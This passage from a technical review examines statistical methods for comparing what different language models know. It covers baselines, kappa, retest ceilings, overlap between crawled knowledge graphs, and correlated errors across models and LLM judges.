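| Jaccard similarity of known facts | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Cohen's kappa, for missing or known facts | 0 | 0.31 |

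Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* when comparing models on 791,060 facts drawn from Arabic Wikipedia. Between models from different families, the Jaccard similarity was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known ones. But the overlap was only 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts, compared with 5 to 12 times for known ones.

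These ratios can mislead in the opposite direction, because a score with a baseline of 0.73 can never exceed 1.4 times chance. Aijaz and colleagues note that the raw difference describes absolute agreement. It is useful for predicting one model's gaps from another's, but it does not show that the models' gaps are more closely related than their knowledge.

Cohen's kappa avoids the asymmetry. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that is possible:

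κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses kappa to test whether image-recognition networks and people make errors on the same images. If a is the number of items in both sets, b and c are the numbers in only one, and d is the number in neither, then, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) shows, kappa is also

κ = 2(ad − bc) ÷ [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

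Kappa is the same for a pair of sets and for their complements. Switching from missing facts to known facts swaps a with d and b with c, which leaves the numerator unchanged and only reorders the two products in the denominator. For the related models in the table, kappa is 2 × (76 × 6 − 14 × 4) ÷ 2,600, or 0.31, in both cases. This symmetry would hold only roughly for Aijaz and colleagues' data, which also include a middle category of weakly known facts.

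Kappa cannot reach 1 when one model has more facts than the other. In the example, even if B had every fact that A has, kappa would reach only 0.62. Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum, although few researchers do. Here that gives 0.5, so the models have half the overlap beyond chance that their sizes allow.

Similarity scores also vary by chance, especially in small samples. Chung and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation around the 0.73 baseline of about 0.04 for 100 facts and 0.004 for 10,000. A Jaccard similarity of 0.78 would therefore be unremarkable with 100 facts but strong evidence of a relationship with 10,000.

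A baseline is hard to set for open-ended crawls because there is no fixed list of entities to draw from. Suppose two crawls each find 1,000 entities. The baseline is 0.33 if they could have drawn on a pool of 2,000, but 0.0005 if the pool held a million. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* compares crawls on unrelated topics, which gives a baseline of zero for exact names, but two crawls about Babylon would easily exceed that. A stricter baseline would use a pool of entities that models in general mention when asked about Babylon.

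### Why popular entities inflate agreement

The formula for E(J) assumes that every fact is equally likely to be known, but most models know the capital of France and few know the mayor of a small town. Suppose a list has 50 famous facts, each of which a model knows with probability 0.9, and 50 obscure ones, each with probability 0.1. Two otherwise unrelated models would both know about 41 of the 100 facts, and each would know about nine that the other does not. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.69, about twice the 0.33 that the formula gives. Kappa is 0.64 over the whole list but zero within either group.

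*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) helps explain this by rewriting kappa as a rescaled covariance. Kappa is positive whenever both models tend to succeed on the same items, whatever the reason. This can happen simply because both do better on famous facts, which appear more often in almost any training text. This agreement is real, but it shows only that both models learned from text about the same popular subjects.

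One solution is to calculate the baseline separately for each level of popularity. Researchers should do the same for the retest ceiling, because one model's repeated crawls of Babylon also overlapped more on popular entities (a Jaccard similarity of 0.51) than on those missing from Wikidata (0.22).

### Permutation calibration

Activation graphs need baselines too. If two models are unrelated, the expected share of common neighbours is k ÷ (n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours per item and n is the number of items. This is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. For spanning trees, the expected share is 2 ÷ n, or about 0.002 for the same number of items.

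*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA's baseline, by contrast, rises with the width of the models, the number of values in each activation vector. For n items represented by purely random vectors of width d, the expected CKA is about d ÷ (n + d), so random noise scores about 0.89 with 1,024 items and a width of 8,192. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their baseline is usually lower, but wider models can still appear more alike because of their width.

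Choosing layers adds to the problem. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare all pairs and report the best score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. If the pairs were independent and their scores followed a bell curve, the best score would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effect, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

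Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep model A's items in order and shuffle model B's, so that A's activations for "poodle" might be paired with B's for "violin". They use the same shuffle in every layer of B, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers, and record the highest. After a few hundred shuffles, they take roughly the 95th percentile of these maximum scores as a threshold:

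calibrated score = max[(observed best score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold), 0]

If the best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.55, the calibrated score is only 0.11. The best layers must be selected in the same way for the shuffled data as for the real data. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, models made of random noise still scored higher as they gained layers.

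A positive calibrated score shows only that two models have some relationship, which is expected of models trained on similar text. Shuffling all the items also destroys broad groupings, so two models that separate animals from tools but agree on nothing within either group could still get a positive score. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data require restricted shuffles. Shuffling animals only with animals, for example, would show whether the models agree on finer distinctions.

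### The retest ceiling

As the retrained sparse autoencoders showed, two measurements of the same model usually differ, so a perfect score is rarely possible. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare computer models with brain recordings, so they estimate a noise ceiling, which *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes as the score the true model would achieve given the noise in the data.

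Researchers can measure the ceiling on similarity between two models by repeating the whole procedure on one model. Aijaz and colleagues retested Gemma-4-12B on 5,004 of their facts, sampling eight new answers to each question. The Jaccard similarity between the two rounds was 0.98 for unknown facts and 0.87 for known ones. The ceiling is far lower for exact names in open-ended crawls. Repeated crawls of Babylon with one model had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33. A score of 0.3 between two models would therefore be very low in the first setting but close to the maximum in the second.

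With both a baseline and a ceiling, a score can be placed on a common scale:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

*Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* (2016) uses such a scale, with 0 for chance and 1 for the noise ceiling. If we borrow Aijaz and colleagues' ceilings for the related models in the table of 100 facts, the score for missing facts becomes (0.81 − 0.73) ÷ (0.98 − 0.73), or about 0.30, and the score for known facts becomes 0.22. These scores are much closer together than the raw scores of 0.81 and 0.25.

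These rescaled scores may still be too low. Model A lacks 90 facts and model B lacks 80, so the Jaccard similarity of their missing facts cannot exceed 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89, even without noise. For known facts, the limit is 0.5. Using these limits as ceilings gives rescaled scores of 0.48 and 0.42. Rescaling by the retest ceiling counts a difference in how much the models know as divergence, while rescaling by the size limit adjusts for that difference and measures their overlap as a share of the maximum possible. Either can be reasonable, but a rescaled score means little unless the report names the ceiling and gives the raw score.

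The ceiling is an estimate. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the average kappa between pairs of human observers was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Aijaz and colleagues measured their ceiling on one model, and another model's answers may be less stable, so a comparison of two models should ideally retest both.

Some ways of estimating a ceiling are also biased. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) notes that a common upper bound compares each participant with a group average that includes that participant. If the data from n participants were pure noise, this bound would approach 1 ÷ √n (0.2 for 25 people) instead of zero. Comparing one crawl with a merged graph that includes it would inflate the ceiling in the same way.

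For correlations, such as RSA scores, there is an alternative that does not use a ceiling. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same model. If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected value is 0.60 / √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.80. This formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may not be true if both models received the same badly worded prompts. The formula also does not apply to Jaccard similarity, which is not a correlation.

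## How much do the elicited graphs of different models overlap?

Two crawls of different language models on the same topic share about a quarter of their entity names, compared with only about a third for two crawls of the same model. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between two models' graphs comes from their knowledge and how much from the crawl.

### Repeated crawls of one topic

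Both figures come from *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, in which Giordano and Razniewski made the GPTKB method cheap enough to repeat. They told the model to return an empty list for any subject outside a chosen topic, which kept the cost of using OpenAI's models to about $80. The topics were ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, Germany's main share index.

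They crawled each topic ten times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and changed nothing between runs. For Babylon, they also ran ten crawls from different seeds, ten in different languages and ten at a higher temperature, which makes the model choose its words more randomly. They then crawled Babylon twice with each of six models.

Only three of the six models finished. GPT-4.1-mini ran out of new names after about three hours, with an average of 1,670 entities. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b stopped at 960 entities and Llama 3.3 70B at 737. The researchers halted the other three after 96 hours. By then, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities and DeepSeek-R1 190,000, compared with 5,199 for Teuken 7B, a small model built for European languages.

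Most of the excess was hallucinated. Llama 4 Scout invented Wikidata-style identifiers, such as "Q768509", and included entities as far off topic as Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. DeepSeek-R1 treated "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken kept breaking the output format and sometimes fell into loops such as "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", where each extra syllable counted as a new entity. The similarity scores between different models exclude these three, so they cover only models without these problems.

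| What changed between Babylon crawls | Jaccard similarity of entity names | Semantic matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Seed entity | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Higher temperature | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language | 0.01 | 21.8% |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Changing the model lowers the Jaccard similarity by only 0.06, but the 0.27 average may include pairs of crawls from the same model. Each of the three models that finished ran twice, which gives 15 pairs of crawls, three of them from the same model. The study does not specify whether its average includes those three. If it does, and they scored 0.33 like the other reruns, the remaining 12 pairs average about 0.26.

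The effect could be larger. The average graph size in the model comparison uses GPT-4.1-mini's mean over its ten ordinary runs. If the similarity average also included all ten runs, 47 of the 91 pairs would come from a single model, and the score between different models would be about 0.21.

Differences in graph size also limit overlap. Llama's graph has 737 entities and GPT-4.1-mini's has 1,670, so their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed 0.44. This limit averages about 0.59 across the three pairs of models and is roughly 0.87 for reruns of GPT-4.1-mini, whose sizes vary by about 12%. As a share of the limit, the overlap between different models is between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on which pairs the average includes, and the overlap between reruns is 0.38. With size taken into account, it is hard to see any difference in overlap between switching models and rerunning the same crawl.

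This estimate is rough, partly because the study reports no separate rerun scores for gpt-oss or Llama. The difference in size is itself a finding, since it is much larger than the variation between reruns. But it may not reflect how much the models know, because the tests of different prompts showed that a new prompt can reverse which of two models has the larger graph.

Changing the language had a far greater effect than changing the model, although the weights stayed the same. Names in different languages rarely match exactly, and machine translation adds noise, but even the semantic score, which used a multilingual embedding model, fell to 21.8%. The Turkish crawl ended with 412 entities, while the Italian one had 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. The Italian, German and French crawls never finished because the model kept adding variants such as "government of Elam" and "government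 of Elam during the Babylonian period". A score of 0.01 between two different models would therefore not by itself show that they had almost no knowledge in common.

### Why reruns differ

To find out why the same model gives such different graphs, Giordano and Razniewski picked 20 entities that appeared in one Babylon crawl but not in another. In ten cases, the second crawl never reached the entities that would have led to the missing one. In three, it lacked the triple that linked to the missing entity. Five entities were present under slightly different names, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", and the program filed the other two as literals. The program never received an empty answer to a query about any of the 20.

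Whether an entity appears in a graph can depend on the path the crawl takes. The Celestial Bull, a beast from Mesopotamian myth, appeared in only two of the ten crawls, but both produced the same seven triples about it. The other eight graphs therefore lack an entity that the model can describe consistently.

The answers themselves can also vary. Every ordinary run started from Hammurabi, so the path made no difference, but the number of triples about him ranged from 14 to 40. The average Jaccard similarity between two runs' answers about him is 0.23, calculated from the study's table of shared triples. All 14 triples from the smallest answer also appeared in the answer with 40, which suggests that the model sometimes just stops earlier.

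Popular entities keep their advantage under looser matching. The researchers measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata. On Babylon, semantic matches between reruns rose from 48.7% for entities missing from Wikidata to 72.3% for the most popular quarter. On the DAX 40, they rose from 50% to 81% for the second most popular quarter, then fell to 78% for the most popular. The researchers report the same trend when the model changes, but they omit that comparison from their plot.

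Another way to get a more stable graph is to keep only what several crawls agree on. The ten Babylon crawls produced 53,320 different triples in total:

| Minimum number of crawls containing the triple | Triples kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53,320 |
| 2 | 20,859 |
| 3 | 12,738 |
| 5 | 6,532 |
| 10 | 1,160 |

About 61% of the triples appeared in a single crawl, and only 2% appeared in all ten. Based on the full set of counts, the average Jaccard similarity is roughly 0.22 for whole triples, compared with 0.33 for entities. Giordano and Razniewski chose a minimum of three crawls, which gives a graph of about ordinary size.

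A separate test compared three groups of three crawls, keeping only the entities common to all three crawls in each group. Semantic matches rose from 58.3% to 75%. This filter probably favours popular entities, and the study did not check whether the triples that recur are more often true. It also applied the filter only to GPT-4.1-mini. Filtering several models' graphs before comparing them would remove much of the noise between runs, but it would require several crawls per model.

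### Three encyclopedias from the same starting point

*LLMpedia* compared models on a much larger scale, but with only one crawl per model. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each write an encyclopedia from memory, starting with an article on Vannevar Bush. For each subject, the model proposes six or seven section headings, writes the article and marks links to other subjects. A program merges spelling variants, and the model then rejects linked subjects that do not deserve an article. If a new subject's embedding is very close to that of an existing subject, the model decides whether the two are duplicates. The remaining subjects join the queue for articles.

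GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, so the comparison uses the first 120,000 subjects from each model. All three models covered 20,417 subjects, or 7.3% of the roughly 280,000 that at least one model covered.

A share common to three sets can't be compared directly with the Babylon scores, which are for pairs. We can convert it by inclusion–exclusion, because adding up the three sets counts every subject shared by two of them twice and every subject shared by all three of them three times:

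union = sum of the three sets − sum of the three pairwise overlaps + overlap of all three

280,000 ≈ 360,000 − sum of the three pairwise overlaps + 20,417

The pairwise overlaps therefore add up to about 100,400, or 33,500 per pair on average. Two sets of 120,000 that share 33,500 subjects have a Jaccard similarity of

33,500 ÷ (240,000 − 33,500) ≈ 0.16

This agrees with the 0.15 to 0.17 that Saeed and Razniewski report for individual pairs. It is about half the similarity between reruns on Babylon, but suggests considerably more overlap than the 7.3% figure does.

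### Does the low overlap show different knowledge?

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the 7.3% "reflects genuine cross-model knowledge divergence". They argue that crawl noise cannot explain it, because the Babylon study found that changing the seed made no more difference than rerunning the crawl. But this shows only that a new seed adds little to the noise between reruns, which was already large. *LLMpedia* also used a temperature of 0 and fixed random seeds, but entities overlapped at only 0.33 between the ordinary Babylon crawls, which used a temperature of 0 too.

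In the Babylon data, three groups of three reruns had 689, 564 and 671 entities common to all three runs. That is about 20% of the entities in each group, given the average size of the crawls and their pairwise overlap. We should therefore compare the 7.3% overlap across three models with roughly 20% across three reruns of one model, rather than with 100%.

Even 20% may be too high for this setting, because the encyclopedia runs stopped early, whereas the Babylon crawls continued until no names were left. DeepSeek's run had accepted 396,000 subjects and Llama's 498,000, but each had produced only about 120,000 articles. About 25,000 of DeepSeek's subjects were within three links of Vannevar Bush, compared with 43,000 for GPT-5-mini and 51,000 for Llama. If the program processed subjects in the order they were queued, between 58% and 79% of each model's 120,000 subjects were four links away,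 in a layer the run had not finished.

Stopping partway through a layer can by itself produce a low overlap. If two models' fourth layers contained the same names and each run reached a random quarter of them, the Jaccard similarity within that layer would be only 0.14. The real queues were not in random order, so we can't use this example to estimate how much overlap the cutoff removed, but the effect could be large.

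The software also discarded about 270,000 of Llama's candidate subjects because it could not read the model's output, compared with fewer than 600 of GPT-5-mini's. Some of those subjects may have returned to the queue through other articles, but others were presumably lost.

A companion paper about the *LLMpedia* website is more cautious, noting that a page without further links may only mark where the crawl stopped, and that a missing fact is not evidence that the model lacks it. Its example is the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language-technology researchers. GPT-5-mini reached the society through the American Educational Research Association, DeepSeek through a federation of computing societies, and Llama through the computer scientist Calvin Mooers. All three gave 1962 as its founding year. DeepSeek's run ended before the program processed the links on the society's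 page, so the society's neighbours might be missing from DeepSeek's encyclopedia for that reason alone.

Other results from *LLMpedia* depend less on the path. In smaller, single-topic crawls, the models started from the same list of subjects and went at most two links further. The average Jaccard similarity between models was 0.19 for ancient Babylon, 0.22 for the US civil rights movement and 0.17 for Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. For 1,000 subjects that all three large encyclopedias covered, entity overlap was 0.19 to 0.21.

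These results make it harder to attribute all of the differences between models to the crawl's route. However, neither comparison includes a rerun of the same model, and GPT-4.1-mini's answers about Hammurabi overlapped with each other at just 0.23. Counting exact triples is different from counting linked entities, so 0.23 is not a proper ceiling for *LLMpedia*, but it suggests that 0.2 could be quite high for two free-form answers about the same subject.

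I would take the 7.3% as evidence that the models write about different subjects, but leave open how much their knowledge differs. Running GPT-5-mini to 120,000 subjects a second time would give a suitable ceiling for comparison, the overlap between two runs of the same model.

### Accuracy on shared and unshared subjects

The articles' accuracy gives some idea of what lies outside the common core. Saeed and Razniewski sampled 1,000 shared subjects and 1,000 from each model's own articles. They used GPT-4.1-nano to extract up to ten claims per article and check whether Wikipedia supported, contradicted or did not settle each one.

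| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared subjects** | | | |
| Subjects with a Wikipedia article | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Claims supported | 88.6% | 85.8% | 79.1% |
| Supported, out of claims that Wikipedia settles | 98.5% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| **Each model's own subjects** | | | |
| Subjects with a Wikipedia article | 72.4% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| Claims supported | 78.6% | 77.6% | 64.5% |
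| Supported, out of claims that Wikipedia settles | 97.8% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

The share of supported claims is 8 to 15 percentage points lower outside the common core, almost entirely because fewer of those claims can be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia. Among the claims that can be, the models are nearly as accurate as they are within the core. Most of the unshared subjects have a Wikipedia article, which is consistent with the models selecting different parts of a large body of real subjects.

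The accuracy figures exclude the 28% to 29% of each model's own subjects that have no Wikipedia article. This group would include invented subjects as well as real but obscure ones. For the subjects in GPT-5-mini's full encyclopedia that have no Wikipedia article, the researchers searched a list of selected websites. They found usable evidence for 72% of these subjects, and it supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%.

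### A fixed list of facts

A fixed list of questions avoids the problem of different paths, because every model answers the same ones. Aijaz and colleagues used a language model to generate 791,060 questions, mostly about Arab culture, from Arabic Wikipedia, and excluded that model from the comparison. Each question has an Arabic version, an English version, and a sentence from Wikipedia that supports the answer.

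The study tested five open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered every question eight times in each language. A fact counts as known if at least 75% of the valid answers are correct, weakly known if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise.

Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even in the most popular tenth by page views, at least 58% were unknown for every model.

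| Jaccard similarity | Unknown facts | Known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different families | 0.75–0.91 | 0.16–0.61 |
| As a multiple of the chance baseline | 1.1–1.6 | 5–12 |
| One model, tested twice | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The study's title, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, matches the raw scores in the first row. Relative to chance, the models' knowledge overlaps more than their ignorance does, but neither comparison is reliable when the unknown sets are so large.

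A high raw Jaccard similarity can reveal little about whether two models miss the same facts. In Arabic, Llama-3.1-8B did not know 93.0% of the facts and gpt-oss-120b did not know 75.2%, so at least 68.2% of the facts must be unknown to both. These percentages alone put the Jaccard similarity of the two unknown sets between 0.68 and 0.81, and it would be 0.71 if the sets were unrelated.

The low scores for known facts also depend on how many facts each model knows. Gemma-4-12B knew 6.5% of the Arabic facts and Gemma-4-31B knew 12.9%, so their Jaccard similarity could not exceed 0.50. Their actual score was 0.40, which means the larger model knew about 85% of what the smaller one knew, so "private" is a misleading description of the smaller model's knowledge. Models from different families overlap less than the two Gemmas, but differences in how much they know limit their scores too. gpt-oss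 knew about 14.6% of the Arabic facts, so it could not score above 0.45 with Gemma-4-12B.

Aijaz and colleagues describe the overlap in unknown facts as close to the retest ceiling, which is fair for a score of 0.91 but not for 0.75. The ceiling also comes from testing one model twice with identical settings. When they let Gemma-4-12B reason before answering, its unknown facts in Arabic had an overlap of 0.85 with those from its original run. Changing one setting can therefore alter a model's unknown set as much as switching to a model from another family does in some pairs.

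### What is left of "ignorance is shared"

Each of these models lacks most of the facts on this list, however we score overlap. Scale helps less than one might expect. Gemma-4-31B has about 2.6 times as many weights as Gemma-4-12B and nearly twice as many of the Arabic facts, but it still lacks 83.1% of them.

The models also miss the same facts more often than expected by chance. When one model did not know a fact, a model from another family did not know it either in 76% to 99% of cases, which is 4 to 22 percentage points above the second model's overall rate of unknown facts. Someone testing a new model could use an existing model's results to guess which facts the new one won't know, although most of the accuracy would come from assuming that it knows very little.

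Popularity probably explains only part of this excess. The share of facts unknown to Gemma-4-12B fell only from 91% in the least viewed tenth of the Arabic facts to 82% in the most viewed tenth. However, page views are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training text, so some facts may still be harder for every model.

Badly worded questions or incomplete lists of accepted answers could have a similar effect, because they would make all the models fail on the same questions. Other language models checked the grading and found error rates of 4.6% to 13.4%, mostly from correct answers marked wrong. A separate audit of 1,500 reference answers found that the supporting sentence contradicted none of them but didn't give enough evidence for 12.1%.

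Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the models share gaps because the same facts are missing from their training data, while what a model learns from rare mentions varies from one training run to the next. This is plausible, but they did not examine the training data or retrain any model. They also report that for 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, the models gave no correct answer in eight attempts. That is too few attempts to rule out the kind of hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found after 1,000 attempts.

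### Open crawls and fixed lists answer different questions

An open crawl measures which subjects and facts a model brings up, while a fixed list of questions measures which ones it can answer. A model might be able to name a Moroccan poet's birthplace but never mention the poet in a crawl of 120,000 subjects. Two models' encyclopedias can therefore overlap little even if the models give many of the same answers to a list of questions.

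A crawl avoids availability bias, but when a fact is missing from the resulting graph, it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't know it. A wrong answer to a question from a fixed list is much better evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, but the results depend on who wrote the list and how hard the questions are.

The difficulty of the list can reverse the pattern in Aijaz and colleagues' title. Suppose two unrelated models know 95% and 90% of the facts on an easy list. By chance alone, the Jaccard similarity would be 0.86 for the facts they know and 0.03 for the facts they lack, so the models would appear to share much of their knowledge but little of their ignorance. The title describes results on a bank of obscure facts about one region, and the same five models might give the opposite result on a school geography quiz.

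A compromise is to give every model the same entities but let each model choose the facts. This removes differences in the path each model takes from entity to entity, and it avoids penalising a model for facts that a predefined list left out. The GPTKB v1.5 website does this for 100 varied entities. Hu and colleagues give the example of the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, for whom GPT produced 40 triples and Llama 14.

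Using a fixed list does not remove the influence of the prompt. On their 500 fixed entities, Giordano and Razniewski found that GPT-5.4's combined score for precision and recall ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 across six prompts. A stronger design would collect every fact that appears in any model's crawled graph and ask all the models about each one. None of these studies has done this.

### Are neighbouring entities equally well known?

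Scores from a fixed list can also show whether a model's gaps are scattered or clustered. *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 on five existing knowledge graphs. Three cover general knowledge from Wikipedia and Wikidata, one covers drugs and diseases, and one covers US politics. The researchers turned each triple into a sentence and asked each model whether each sentence was true or false.

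An entity's score K is the share of its triples that the model accepts as true. To see whether neighbours have similar scores, Sahu and colleagues calculated what they call knowledge homophily:

H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbours u of v

If a model accepts 80% of the triples about Munich, and 70% and 100% of those about its two neighbours, the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so H is 1 minus their average, or 0.85. Average H was above 0.5 for every model and graph, and the most common values for individual entities were around 0.8. Sahu and colleagues conclude that models tend to have similar levels of knowledge about connected entities.

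The averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because unrelated entities would also have an average H of at least 0.5. For any set of scores between 0 and 1, two entities picked at random differ by at most 0.5 on average. If 80% of entities scored 1 and the rest scored 0, random pairs would have an average H of 0.68. Neighbours also share at least one triple, which counts towards both scores and automatically makes the scores more alike.

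Asking only about statements that the graphs contain is also a problem, because a model that always answered "true" would score 1 on every entity and show perfect homophily. Some of the similarity may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "true".

A later study, *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025), supplies the missing baseline by comparing neighbours with randomly sampled entities. It found that neighbours' scores were more alike. The effect seems real but modest. When Sahu and colleagues predicted an entity's score without any other information about the entities, using its neighbours improved accuracy by only two to four percentage points.

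Clustering of this kind would make a crawl's results depend more on the path it takes. If a model stores little knowledge about one entity, it probably also stores less about the entities around it, so a few missing links could cut off a whole group. Clustering also means that facts about connected entities are not independent, so comparing two models on 10,000 such facts is less precise than comparing them on 10,000 independent ones.

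The pattern appears in all five models, with some variation. For Gemini and GPT-4o, neighbours were most alike in one of the general graphs, while no graph stood out for DeepSeek. All five also tended to score higher on entities with more connections. But two models could have equally clustered knowledge, and so identical homophily, even if one knew the drugs and the other the politicians. Sahu and colleagues had scores for the same entities from all five models, so they could have compared the models directly, but they analysed each one separately.

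## When models agree on a fact, are they right?

A triple that appears in several models' graphs looks better supported than one in a single graph. How much better depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three models each judge 1,000 statements true or false, and each gets 100 of them wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong about a given statement is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Now suppose that 80 of the statements fool all three models and that each model makes 20 further mistakes that the others avoid. Each model is still 90% accurate, but they now vote unanimously for the wrong answer on 80 statements instead of about one.

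| Out of 1,000 statements | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 860 |
| Two right, one wrong | 243 | 60 |
| One right, two wrong | 27 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 80 |
| Majority vote wrong | 28 | 80 |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1% | 8.5% |

A majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% when the models' errors are independent, but only to 8% when the errors are mostly shared. The models also agree more often when they share errors (940 times, compared with 730), so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that they are right.

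Two models that both get a true-or-false question wrong must give the same answer, but in a crawl, a model can name any city as someone's birthplace. If three mistaken models each picked at random from 100 plausible cities, all three would name the same one only once in 10,000 times. So when the same false triple appears in several graphs, the models probably share a source of error.

### How often models make the same mistake

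The largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards, with 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

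When both models in a pair answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so part of the excess may come from the questions. But a falsehood plausible enough to mislead every model would also get into every model's graph.

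Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the factors associated with shared errors. On HELM, having the same developer raised the rate of shared errors by about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with a predicted rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy raised the rate by only about five points, slightly less than sharing a developer or a base architecture did. More accurate models also had more closely related errors in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

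Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy in a different way. Their measure, CAPA, uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own output probabilities. Two different wrong answers therefore count as disagreement, whereas a kappa based only on right and wrong would count them as agreement. For questions with m options, chance agreement is

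p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B) ÷ (m − 1)

where p_A and p_B are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If both are 0.9 and each question has ten options, chance agreement is 0.811. Two such models that agree 87% of the time have a CAPA of 0.31.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

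Both studies thus find that more capable models make more similar errors, but these models can still share fewer errors in total. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those. They share an error on 7.5% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on 6% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they share an error on only 4.8%. A graph merged from better models could therefore contain fewer falsehoods, but voting would be less effective at removing them.

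Shared errors also affect how researchers check a graph when they use a model as the judge. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). These judges had no answer key, whereas the judges that checked the GPTKB triples had web search results, which should reduce the problem.

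### Does a model from another family help?

A natural remedy is to combine models from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

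effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for plain facts.

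Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help explain why adding another family can achieve so little. They calculate how often two models accept the same false statement:

both accept = p_A × p_B + r × √[p_A(1 − p_A)] × √[p_B(1 − p_B)]

Here, p_A and p_B are the shares of false statements that each model accepts. The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false statements, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and up to 5% when the first model makes all of the second model's errors too. Using a model from another family may reduce the second term, but it reduces the first only if that model is also more accurate.

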